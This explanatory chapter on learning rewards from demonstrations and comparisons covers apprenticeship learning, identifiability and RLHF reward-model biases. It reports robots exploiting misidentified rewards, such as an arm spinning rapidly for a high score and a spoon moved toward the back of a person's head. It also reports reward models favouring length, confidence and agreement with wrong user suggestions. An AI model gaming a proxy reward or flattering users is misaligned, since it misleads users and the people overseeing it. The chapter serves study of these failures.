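
Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, the field's word for attributes:

$$R(s) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s)$$

Here $\phi_k(s)$ is the amount of feature $k$ at place $s$, and $w_k$ is its weight. A reward with a separate number for each place is a special case in which every place has its own feature. The weight on the feature "being Mill Road" is then an option constant.

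Their method relies on a simple fact about sums. Add up how much of each feature a policy collects on an average trip, discounting later steps by a factor $\gamma$, and call the resulting list of totals $\mu$. The policy's expected reward is $w \cdot \mu$. Two policies with the same totals therefore earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. A learner can do as well as the driver by matching her totals, even if it never finds out what she wants. The procedure is:

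1. Estimate the driver's totals, $\mu_E$, from her demonstrations.
2. Start with any policy and calculate its totals.
3. Find the weights, with an overall length of at most 1, under which the driver beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
4. Stop if that margin is no bigger than a small number, $\varepsilon$, set in advance.
5. Otherwise use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, calculate its totals, add it to the collection and go back to step 3.

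At the end, a person can inspect the policies and pick one. Alternatively, the program can choose among them at random before each trip, with probabilities that bring the average totals within $\varepsilon$ of the driver's. If $\mu$ stands for those averages and $w^*$ for her true weights, whose sizes add up to at most 1, then

$$|\,w^* \cdot \mu - w^* \cdot \mu_E\,| \;\le\; \|w^*\|\,\|\mu - \mu_E\| \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

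so the learner's performance by her own unknown standard is within $\varepsilon$ of hers. Abbeel and Ng also proved that the procedure always stops, and that with $k$ features it is enough to watch

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trips to get this result with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of places doesn't appear in the formula, which is a large advantage of shared features. With $\delta$ at 5%, a reward with one feature for each of 10,000 places needs about 2,150 times as many trips, by this bound, as a reward with ten features.

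The procedure can match the driver's totals with the wrong weights, as it does for the morning route. Let the two features be minutes of driving and minutes under trees, and ignore discounting. Mill Road's totals are 8 and 8, and the highway's are 5 and 0. If the procedure starts with the highway, the weights that give the widest margin are proportional to the differences, 3 and 8. Scaled to a length of 1, they are 0.35 per minute of driving and 0.94 per minute under trees. Mill Road is the best route for those weights, so the totals match exactly and the procedure stops. But the learned reward increases with driving time, so a car using it would choose a twenty-minute road over a ten-minute road with equal shade.

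Abbeel and Ng warned that their method may not recover the true reward. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests treating the learned reward as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner's earlier attempts. Such a classifier could use this driver's extra minutes to distinguish her from a car on the highway, even though she would rather not spend them.

The weights were better in their driving simulator, which had 15 features describing the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including avoiding collisions and hitting as many cars as possible. Judged by eye, the method imitated every style, and the weights mostly made sense. For example, the weight on collisions was −0.08 when the driver avoided them and +0.23 when the driver tried to hit cars.

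In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The learned weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left and −0.51 for the right, although the driver had shown no preference between the left and right lanes. The difference between those two weights had no effect on the imitation, since the learned policy never left the middle lane. But if roadworks closed that lane, the car would move left because of the higher weight.

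### In a new town

Engineers often want to learn the reward because they hope to use it elsewhere. Abbeel and Ng thought it natural to learn rewards because the whole field takes the reward to be the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. In cases described in University of Toronto lecture slides, weights learned from demonstrations successfully guided driving in an unseen parking lot and movement over unseen terrain.

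Suppose the driver's car has learned one of three rewards. All of them charge 1 per minute, and each adds a bonus of at least 3 for something different. This is what the car would do:

| Routes on offer | Bonus for Mill Road | Bonus for trees | Bonus for reaching her son's school |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, as before | Mill Road | Mill Road | Mill Road |
| At home, after the council fells the trees | Mill Road | Highway | Mill Road |
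| At home, after the school opens a gate onto the highway | Mill Road | Mill Road | Highway |
| New town: 5-minute highway or 7-minute road with trees | Highway | Road with trees | Highway |
| New town: 5-minute highway or 7-minute bare road past his new school | Highway | Highway | Road past the school |
| New town: 5-minute highway or 12-minute road with trees | Highway | Unknown | Highway |

The car with a bonus for Mill Road takes the highway everywhere in the new town only because all three rewards share a penalty per minute. If it had learned only a separate number for each place, every new street would have a reward of zero and the car would have no reason to prefer any route. The last row has an "unknown" because the demonstration showed that trees were worth at least three minutes to her but set no upper limit. A car with a tree bonus of 3 would take the highway there, while one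 with a bonus of 30 would drive the extra seven minutes.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't help here because it applies only to the road network in which the driver gave her demonstrations. It also weakens if the list of features is incomplete. They showed that the learner's shortfall can grow in proportion to the largest reward that the features miss at any one place. If nobody recorded schools, the missed reward could be the whole reason for her trip.

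### The school as a means

The driver who drops off her son takes Mill Road to get to the school, not because she likes the road or anything about it. An observer in one town can't easily tell a means from an end, because he would predict the same route if he placed the reward earlier, at the turning, instead of at the school gate.

In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described exactly how much freedom he has. They studied choosers with some randomness, who in the simplest case follow the logit choice rule at every junction. If each action leads to one definite next place, $s'$, the rewards that fit are

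$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s')$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that she takes action $a$ at place $s$. The observer can learn $\pi$ by watching her, but he may choose any values $V$ he likes. If he sets them all to zero, the reward depends on the turns themselves, as if she enjoyed turning into Mill Road. If he gives higher values to places nearer the school, the reward moves towards the school.

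Watching her in a second environment can remove this freedom. Cao and colleagues showed that if the same reward governs her choices in two sufficiently different environments, an observer can recover it up to a constant. The new school gate makes the environments different enough, since a driver who wanted to reach the school will switch to the highway and one who enjoyed the turning won't. But the second environment must contain the same places with different connections between them, so the observer learns the reward she attaches to Mill Road and to the school, but not how much she would value a tree-lined street in another town.

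### What she believes about the road ahead

Someone choosing a means relies on beliefs about where it leads, and those beliefs can be wrong. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) studied this problem for learners that ask a person to compare two short stretches of behaviour. In their chess example, a player may often prefer the stretch in which the opponent loses a queen, but only because she expects it to lead to a win. A learner that took the capture as her goal would be mistaken about what she wants.

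They compare three accounts of how people score such stretches. The *partial return* is the reward collected during the stretch. The *cumulative advantage* adds up, for each action, how much worse it is than the best action available at that point. The *bootstrapped return* is the partial return plus the value the person places on where the stretch ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

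Suppose reaching the school is worth 10 to the driver and each minute of driving subtracts 1. She compares a two-minute clip on the highway with a three-minute clip on Mill Road, both starting at the same junction. She thinks the highway clip ends six minutes from the school and the Mill Road clip ends one minute from it. In fact, the school has just opened its new gate, one minute from the end of the highway clip.

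| Score | Highway clip | Mill Road clip |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −3 |
| Cumulative advantage, by her beliefs | −4 | 0 |
| Cumulative advantage, with the new gate | 0 | −1 |
| Bootstrapped return, by her beliefs | 2 | 6 |

When she picks Mill Road, a learner that assumes partial returns can explain her choice only by adding reward to Mill Road. A learner that uses cumulative advantage and has the gate on its map will also wrongly add reward there if it assumes she knows about the gate, because on the true map her choice loses a minute for no reason. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return can attribute her choice to the value she places on the end of the clip, and leave the reward at the school.

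We can't tell from one comparison how much of her score comes from reward and how much from value. Comparing clips that end in the same place helps, because the value of the ending cancels and only the rewards along the way can explain her choice.

Marklund and Van Roy's *alignment theorem* states when this division gives the right goals. Its first axiom is that some reward function describes the person's preferences over entire futures. Its second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it, based on a single set of beliefs, which may be wrong, about how the agent will behave and how the world works. If both axioms hold, some pair of reward and value functions describes her choices between clips, and the reward function in any such pair ranks entire futures correctly. Her beliefs only shift the recovered reward by a constant, the average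 reward she expects in the long run, and subtracting the same constant everywhere doesn't change the ranking.

The constant is the same everywhere only if she thinks the effects of each clip eventually wear off. If she believed that one clip ended with the car wrecked for good, this condition would fail, so the theorem does not cover some of the choices that matter most.

To test the method, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward from each. The learner needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares, though it learned faster from clips with a shared ending. Because the simulated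 people chose by the formula that the learner assumed, the test shows that a learner can separate goals from beliefs when people choose this way, but not whether real people do.

The bootstrapped model is partly protected if its assumption about how people judge clips is wrong. If people score clips by partial return, the learner can still find the right reward by setting every value to zero. But if they choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, all three models can fail.

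### Mistakes that look like values

The driver may also have planned badly, perhaps because she formed the habit of taking Mill Road before the highway opened. An observer who assumes she plans well will infer that something on Mill Road is worth three minutes to her.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could learn a person's reward and her planning errors together. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns any reward into a policy. Many pairs produce the same route:

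| How she plans | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Sensibly | Trees |
| As badly as possible | No trees |
| By making the same turns whatever she wants | Nothing |
| By taking whichever turn pays most immediately | To make exactly the turns she makes |

Any reward fits her behaviour if the observer can choose which planner to pair with it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that he already knows what she would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. If a machine tried to help her on this basis, then whatever policy it followed, its loss under some possible reward would be at least half of the worst possible loss.

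When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. By that measure the last two rows of the table are very simple, because a program can build either of them from the driver's policy with a few extra instructions. The last row is also the most extreme object-specific reading, since it gives the driver a separate liking for every turn. The second row is about as simple as the first, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes little more than two minus signs. So an observer can't use simplicity to determine whether the driver likes trees or hates them.

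They argue, without proving it, that the true pair is more complex than the last two rows. A realistic planner has to include the strength of every human bias, and how that strength varies between situations. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results about simplicity also depend on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the true pair could be the shortest program, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

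An observer who knows the driver's whole policy can predict her route equally well from any row of the table. A machine that acts for her needs the right row to give her what she wants, because a car that plans perfectly will take her to the trees or away from them depending on the reward it is given.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. Their theorem implies that people's frequent agreement about when someone is being irrational must rest on shared assumptions that no one could have learned from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few would be enough. Earlier researchers had already inferred preferences and errors together by assuming particular errors, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe an approach that starts with a planner that makes only random mistakes and adjusts it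 to fit a person's systematic ones.

Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, uses one such assumption to handle temptation. Suppose Mill Road passes a bakery, and the driver keeps stopping for pastries she would rather not eat. Milli proves that an observer who treats a tempted person as rational can't recover the preferences she had beforehand. He can recover them by asking her in advance to compare menus, or sets of options. If she prefers a satnav that offers only the highway to one that offers both roads, she wants to avoid the bakery, since a driver who felt no temptation would never benefit from having fewer options. With $n$ items, the number of comparisons he needs grows in proportion to $n^2 \log n$, or $n \log n$ for an approximate answer. The method assumes that people foresee their temptations correctly, but a driver who wrongly thinks she can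 resist the pastries would choose the satnav with both roads.

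## Training a reward model on pairs of answers

Companies that build chatbots also ask people to compare behaviour, in this case text. A rater reads a question and two answers and marks the better one. Engineers use many such comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score, and then use the scores to train a chatbot. They call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

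The chatbot will write answers that no rater has seen, so option constants are as little help here as they were with BART. A reward model could fit the training comparisons by storing a separate score for each answer, but to score new answers it must weight attributes that many answers share. The engineers have therefore adopted the general-value reading before collecting any data. The remaining question is which attribute explains a rater's choice.

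### How comparisons become scores

The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal representation of a question and an answer into one number, $r$. The logit choice rule, applied to a menu of two answers, turns their scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. Machine-learning researchers know this two-option version as the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 article by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Training adjusts the network to reduce the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

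$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))}\right)$$

If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the winner scores 2 points more than the loser, and rises to 2.13 if the winner scores 2 points less.

The loss formula doesn't include the rater's reason for choosing an answer. If the chosen answer was more accurate, longer and more confident than the other, giving more weight to any of those attributes lowers the loss. Formatting can also gain weight this way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) proposes a method to correct for the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and asterisks used for bold type.

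### How scores steer a chatbot

The simplest way to use the scores is *best-of-N* selection: the chatbot writes N candidate answers to a question and the user gets the one with the highest score. The alternative is to train the chatbot to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the way it wrote before. The penalty is a number $\beta$ multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities of the possible answers are from the old ones. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the solution to this problem:

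$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the chatbot writes answer $y$. A smaller $\beta$ lets the scores change the chatbot more. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different chatbots.

### When the better answer is usually longer

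Suppose every pair contains one accurate answer and one inaccurate one. Raters care only about accuracy and pick the accurate answer 90% of the time. In 80% of pairs, the accurate answer is 100 words longer than the other, and in the rest it is 100 words shorter.

If the accurate answer were always the longer one, the prior would decide how the credit divides, as it did for the teas. Here the two attributes come apart in one pair out of five, so enough comparisons would put all the weight on accuracy, provided the reward model could tell which answer was accurate. But it's much easier to detect length than to check facts. Suppose the network contains an imperfect check that picks out the accurate answer some of the time. With unlimited comparisons, the best-fitting weights are:

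| How often the check is right | Weight on passing the check | Weight on 100 extra words | Raters' choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a guess) | 0 | 1.05 | 74% |
| 70% | 0.55 | 0.98 | 74% |
| 90% | 1.31 | 0.67 | 82% |
| 100% | 2.20 | 0 | 90% |

The reward model gives length a positive weight in every row but the last, even though none of the raters cares about it. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't remove that weight, because length helps to predict accuracy when the check is unreliable. Removing length from the model would also make it look worse. With a check that is right 70% of the time, the model would then predict only 66% of the raters' choices.

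### Picking the best of many candidates

Take the model with the 90% check. A candidate that passes the check gets 1.31 points, and so does one that fails it but is about 195 words longer. Now let the chatbot write several candidates for each question. Suppose half of them are accurate, their lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 words, and length has nothing to do with accuracy. These are the approximate results of choosing the highest-scoring candidate:

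| Candidates | Chosen answer is accurate | Extra words in chosen answer | Share of the rise in score due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | – |
| 2 | 67% | 40 | 49% |
| 8 | 86% | 110 | 55% |
| 64 | 90% | 210 | 68% |
| 1,024 | 90% | 300 | 76% |

Selection helps a great deal at first, but a candidate can pass the check only once, while there is almost always a longer candidate to find. By 64 candidates, accuracy has reached the limit the check allows. Going to 1,024 adds nearly 100 words and almost no accuracy, although the scores keep rising.

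Training the chatbot on the scores has the same effect. With $\beta$ at 1, 73% of its answers are accurate and the average answer is 67 words longer than before. With $\beta$ at 0.25, 90% are accurate and the average answer is 268 words longer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, accuracy is still 90%, but the average answer is 671 words longer.

In this example, the extra length only wastes the reader's time. If longer answers also contained more mistakes, stronger selection could eventually make the answers less accurate.

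### Robots that learned the wrong reward

Engineers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from training. A model that had only memorised its training answers would fail, but one that had learned to reward the wrong attribute could easily pass if that attribute occurred alongside the right one in the test comparisons, as it did in training.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how badly a robot can behave after its reward model passes such a test. For each of three simulated tasks with a known true reward, they used that reward to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements, trained a small neural network on the labels, and trained a robot to maximise the network's scores. For comparison, they trained other robots directly on the true reward.

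| Task | New comparisons predicted | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The robots did learn. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the less successful robot a higher score than the more successful one. In the reaching task, the less successful robot scored 45.0 and the more successful one scored 3.4.

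The reaching robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. Its reward model's input included the arm's joint angles and speeds, which had no effect on the true reward. In the training data, faster movements happened to be slightly better on average, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly affected the scores of the test movements, but the robot could spin much faster than any of them, fast enough to get a high score. When Tien and colleagues removed these nuisance features from the input, the robot did much better, and the improvement was almost proportional to the number of features removed.

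Removing nuisance features didn't help with feeding, because the mistake involved a feature that mattered. In most of the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving closer to the mouth also meant moving further back. The rules "get close to the mouth" and "move back" fit those examples equally well and differ only once the spoon passes the mouth. The reward model rewarded moving the spoon back, and the robot moved it towards the back of the person's head.

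The scratching robot turned the last part of its arm in circles. Adding data, enlarging the network and removing nuisance features did not fix this. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers gave the reward model an extra feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched properly. The network already had the information to work this out, but an attribute that depends on several measurements at once is harder to learn than the speed of a joint.

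High test accuracy was also a poor guide to which reward model was safer to use. When the researchers added noise to the labels, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-back comparisons produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

### Early evidence on length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied language models using three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model generated a better and a worse reply by following different instructions.

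| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was the longer one | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Rise in score during training not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The researchers calculated the last row by comparing answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, training raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and answers of a given length scored hardly any better than before.

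The raters' preference for longer answers was much weaker than the correlation between length and the reward models' scores. Singhal and colleagues found that the models had trouble learning most comparisons, and that their confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, even when the rater had chosen the shorter one. This fits the worked example, in which length gets more credit when the model is bad at detecting what raters want.

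The researchers also trained language models without a reward model, rewarding them only for getting close to a target length. On WebGPT, a simulated judge preferred the results to the original model's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training with the full reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judge was a set of language models that may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain these results. When the researchers had the original model write eight answers and kept the longest, the judge preferred the longest answer only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though these answers were longer than the length-trained model's.

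One remedy was to discard comparisons until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between length and score, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack, it led to shorter answers that the judge preferred to those from ordinary training. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62.

### Length in current reward models

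Developers have since trained reward models on data selected to discourage a preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models and an older one. For each school maths problem in a set, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded correct answer nearly three times as long. A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would rate the padded answer above the wrong one as often as it did the short correct answer.

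The older model did no better than chance when the correct and wrong answers were of similar length, but it often chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several of the newer models, however, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers seem to have overcorrected, so that length counts against an answer.

However, the weight that the new models give to length evidently depends on the question. One of the models that penalised padded maths answers tended to score longer answers higher on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, where the correlation between length and score was 0.27.

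Besides length, reward models give too much weight to confidence and to agreement with the user. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues also took questions that each model had answered correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

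The researchers tried to remove each of these biases from inside the network. For length, they averaged the network's internal state over long correct answers and over short ones, took the difference, and removed that component from the internal state for every new answer before the network calculated its score. They tested this by using the scores to choose the best of 64 candidate answers. On maths problems, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

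The method didn't work for agreement with users. A reward model should favour agreeing with a user who is right, but the researchers couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing some of that useful agreement or causing other problems.

### What happens when engineers penalise length

An engineer could correct the reward model in the worked example by subtracting 0.67 points for every 100 words. This would leave accuracy as the only attribute with any weight. Real answers have many other attributes, and penalizing one can make the others more important.

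Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with one of the recent reward models, subtracting a penalty for length from the reward. They compared no penalty with two levels of penalty, and repeated the training four times at each level. As the penalty rose, the average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes.

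They call this *reward bias substitution*. It makes sense in this case because reward models already give lower scores to uncertain answers, and admitting uncertainty takes extra words, which the length penalty also discouraged.

A correction can also fail to remove the bias it targets. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that adjusts scores for length. Across all questions together, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same question. Among answers to the same maths problem, the correction strengthened this correlation for the four recent reward models.

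They also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the bias elsewhere or makes the chatbot worse. Even knowing the true reward of every answer in the set isn't enough, because the outcome also depends on which answers the chatbot tends to write. They recommend applying the corrected reward model to at least two different chatbots and measuring the length, confidence and flattery of the resulting answers. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had worked in this sense.

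Both 2026 papers have the same first two authors. The experiment with the length penalty used one small language model, so the size of the drop in accuracy may not carry over to larger systems, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

### Adding pairs that separate the attributes

Another approach is to change the comparisons so that length and quality are no longer correlated. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Crome, which adds two kinds of artificial pairs to the raters' comparisons.

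For the first kind, a language model lists the attributes that make an answer to the question good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible. The better version counts as the winner. Such rewrites are *counterfactual* because they show how the answer would read if only that attribute were different.

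For the second kind, the researchers take two existing answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use now, so the pair counts as a tie. If one answer is longer or has more bold type, the reward model has to learn to ignore the difference. The loss for a tied pair is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+e^{-d}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+e^{d}\right)$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two scores. It is smallest when $d$ is zero. These pairs do the same job as a week in which the two teas cost the same, and nobody has to list the misleading attributes in advance.

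In the worked example, suppose engineers add one tied pair for every real comparison, with answers that differ by 100 words but get the same result on the 90% check. The weight on length falls from 0.67 to 0.23, and the weight on the check rises from 1.31 to 1.42. An answer that fails the check would now have to be about 600 words longer, instead of 195, to score as well as one that passes. The model still predicts 82% of the raters' choices.

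Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark that Fein and colleagues used. They compared it with a plain reward model and with RRM, an older method that also adds artificial pairs. These are the percentages of pairs that each model ranked correctly, using the Bradley–Terry loss and the largest of the three base models they tried:

| | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
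|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety, and Crome did worse than RRM on both kinds of chat. In a separate test, the researchers reworded answers or added irrelevant text without changing the answers' meaning. A version of Crome with a different scoring method beat RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change, although it had not been trained on any of them.

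Each reward model also chose the best of several candidate answers, and GPT-4 judged the results. With 4 candidates, Crome's choice won 28% of the time and the plain model's won 14%, with the rest tied. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45% and 22%. Crome's lead grew because there were fewer ties; it won about two-thirds of the untied cases with both 4 and 32 candidates. GPT-4 may also favour some of the same superficial attributes as a reward model.

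A large network trained on the tied pairs could learn to ignore length only when an answer is off the subject, and still reward length when the answer is relevant. The results with reworded answers suggest that the network learns more than this, because those answers were relevant to their questions.

### Raters who chose for different reasons

In all these examples, a single set of weights could describe what the raters wanted. In practice, companies pool the choices of many raters, and two people can choose the same answer for different reasons or disagree because they want different things. If half the raters prefer long answers and half prefer short ones just as strongly, length gets a weight of zero, as if nobody cared about it.

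*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater was and what instructions they were following.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for students from poor families. Suppose 80% of users are in this group, and mentioning the grant lowers the utility of each by 1 unit but raises that of each low-income user by 10. The average user then gains 1.2 units. But if everyone picks the answer they like better, the answer without the grant wins 80% of comparisons and gets the higher score. The comparisons record which answer each user preferred, but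 not how much it mattered to them. The researchers proved that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons of this kind, however many there are.

They also worked out that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often and the reward model is flexible enough, it ranks answers by the average share of comparisons each one wins. This is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a well-known voting rule, and it can put an answer first even though most people prefer another. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Answer B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score even though most raters like A best.

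Raters who understand this can gain by lying. If A's supporters claim to like C better than B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to only 50%, and A comes first.

To test the effect of hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, without labeling the combined data by which instructions each rater had followed. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

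| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpful answer identified |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both, pooled | 25% | 68% |

The pooled model sometimes traded one goal for the other, so a harmful answer could get a high score by being very helpful. The researchers instead trained the model to give each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when raters with different aims would disagree about it, and judged the answer by a score near the bottom of that range. In one version of this method, the share of harmful answers that scored higher than the alternative fell to 13%, while the more helpful answer still scored higher 66% of the time. When they used the average of the range, the share of harmful answers was 32%, worse than for the ordinary pooled model, so the improvement came from using the low score. They measured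 only the scores and didn't train a chatbot on them.

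## Testing language models on a user's next choice

A chatbot that shops or books appointments for someone has to predict what that person would choose. A reward model trained on the pooled choices of many raters helps little with this. The chatbot may have only a few of the person's past choices to work from, given in its prompt.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests how language models interpret a record of someone's choices. It describes a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even if that means waiting longer for an appointment. These doctors all happen to work in family medicine. An assistant that attributes the choices to the explanations will recommend any doctor who explains things well, whatever their specialty, while one that attributes them to the specialty might recommend a family doctor who doesn't explain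 the options.

### A choice between legal assistants

Each question in the benchmark starts with a list of choices that an invented user has made between two AI agents. In one example, the user chooses four times between agents that help with legal work. Each time, the user picks an agent that tries to avoid harm and sends frequent updates over one that concentrates on correcting past errors and sends updates only when necessary. The test question then swaps the updates:

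| | Avoids harm | Corrects past errors |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent updates | Chosen in all four examples | Option B in the test |
| Updates only when necessary | Option A in the test | Turned down in all four examples |

The language model has to predict which option the user would be more likely to choose. Ashkinaze and colleagues call avoiding harm a *deep value* and a liking for frequent updates a *shallow preference*. Answer A matches the deep value and B the shallow preference. The main result is the percentage of questions on which a model's answer matches the deep value.

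The agents in the test are always new, so both answers depend on reading the user's choices as evidence of a more general value. The benchmark therefore measures which of two attributes a model uses to explain those choices, much as a reward model may attribute choices to either accuracy or length.

### How the researchers built the questions

The benchmark uses eleven values. Six are duties from the moral philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and making up for past wrongs, reworded to apply to AI agents. The benchmark leaves out a seventh duty, gratitude, because it was unclear what a grateful agent should do. The other five are the social values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values: security, conformity, tradition, universalism and benevolence.

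For the surface features, the researchers asked GPT-4o for pairs of opposites with no moral content, such as formal and informal address, and had 38 pairs after removing duplicates. Online participants rated how shallow each pair was, how evenly people would divide between the two sides, and how many interactions with AI it would apply to. The researchers kept 20 pairs.

They took the settings from a list of startups that the investment firm Y Combinator had funded to build AI assistants, and grouped them into eight areas, including law, finance and healthcare. They took typical work activities for each area from a U.S. Department of Labor database. A language model then wrote the choices from this material. There were 400 combinations of values, features and setting. Each had ten test questions, asked with records of three different lengths, for a total of 12,000 questions per model.

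Two groups of people checked a sample of the written choices. In the first check, 20 participants learned which of two values a user preferred and predicted which agent that user would choose. They picked the agent with the preferred value in 91% of 200 trials. In the second check, 21 participants learned which value and feature went with each agent and matched these descriptions to the written options. They were right in 98% of 210 trials.

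The checks show that people can recognise the values and features in the text, but the participants never had to work out a user's value from a series of choices, as language models must in the benchmark. The first check is also weak evidence that values guide people's choices between AI agents, because the participants had just seen a practice question with an explanation of why the user would pick the agent with the preferred value.

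### Thirty per cent

The nine models gave 104,725 usable answers and followed the value in 30% of them. The researchers also ran a smaller set of questions with two changes to the prompt. One asked the model to reason step by step and write a 50-word explanation before answering. The other told it to go by the user's underlying values if these conflicted with shallow preferences. These are the percentages of answers that followed the value:

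| Model | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40 | 37 | 44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 30 | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35 | 21 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34 | 30 | 37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 23 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 20 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24 | 19 | 30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 23 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23 | 21 | 27 |
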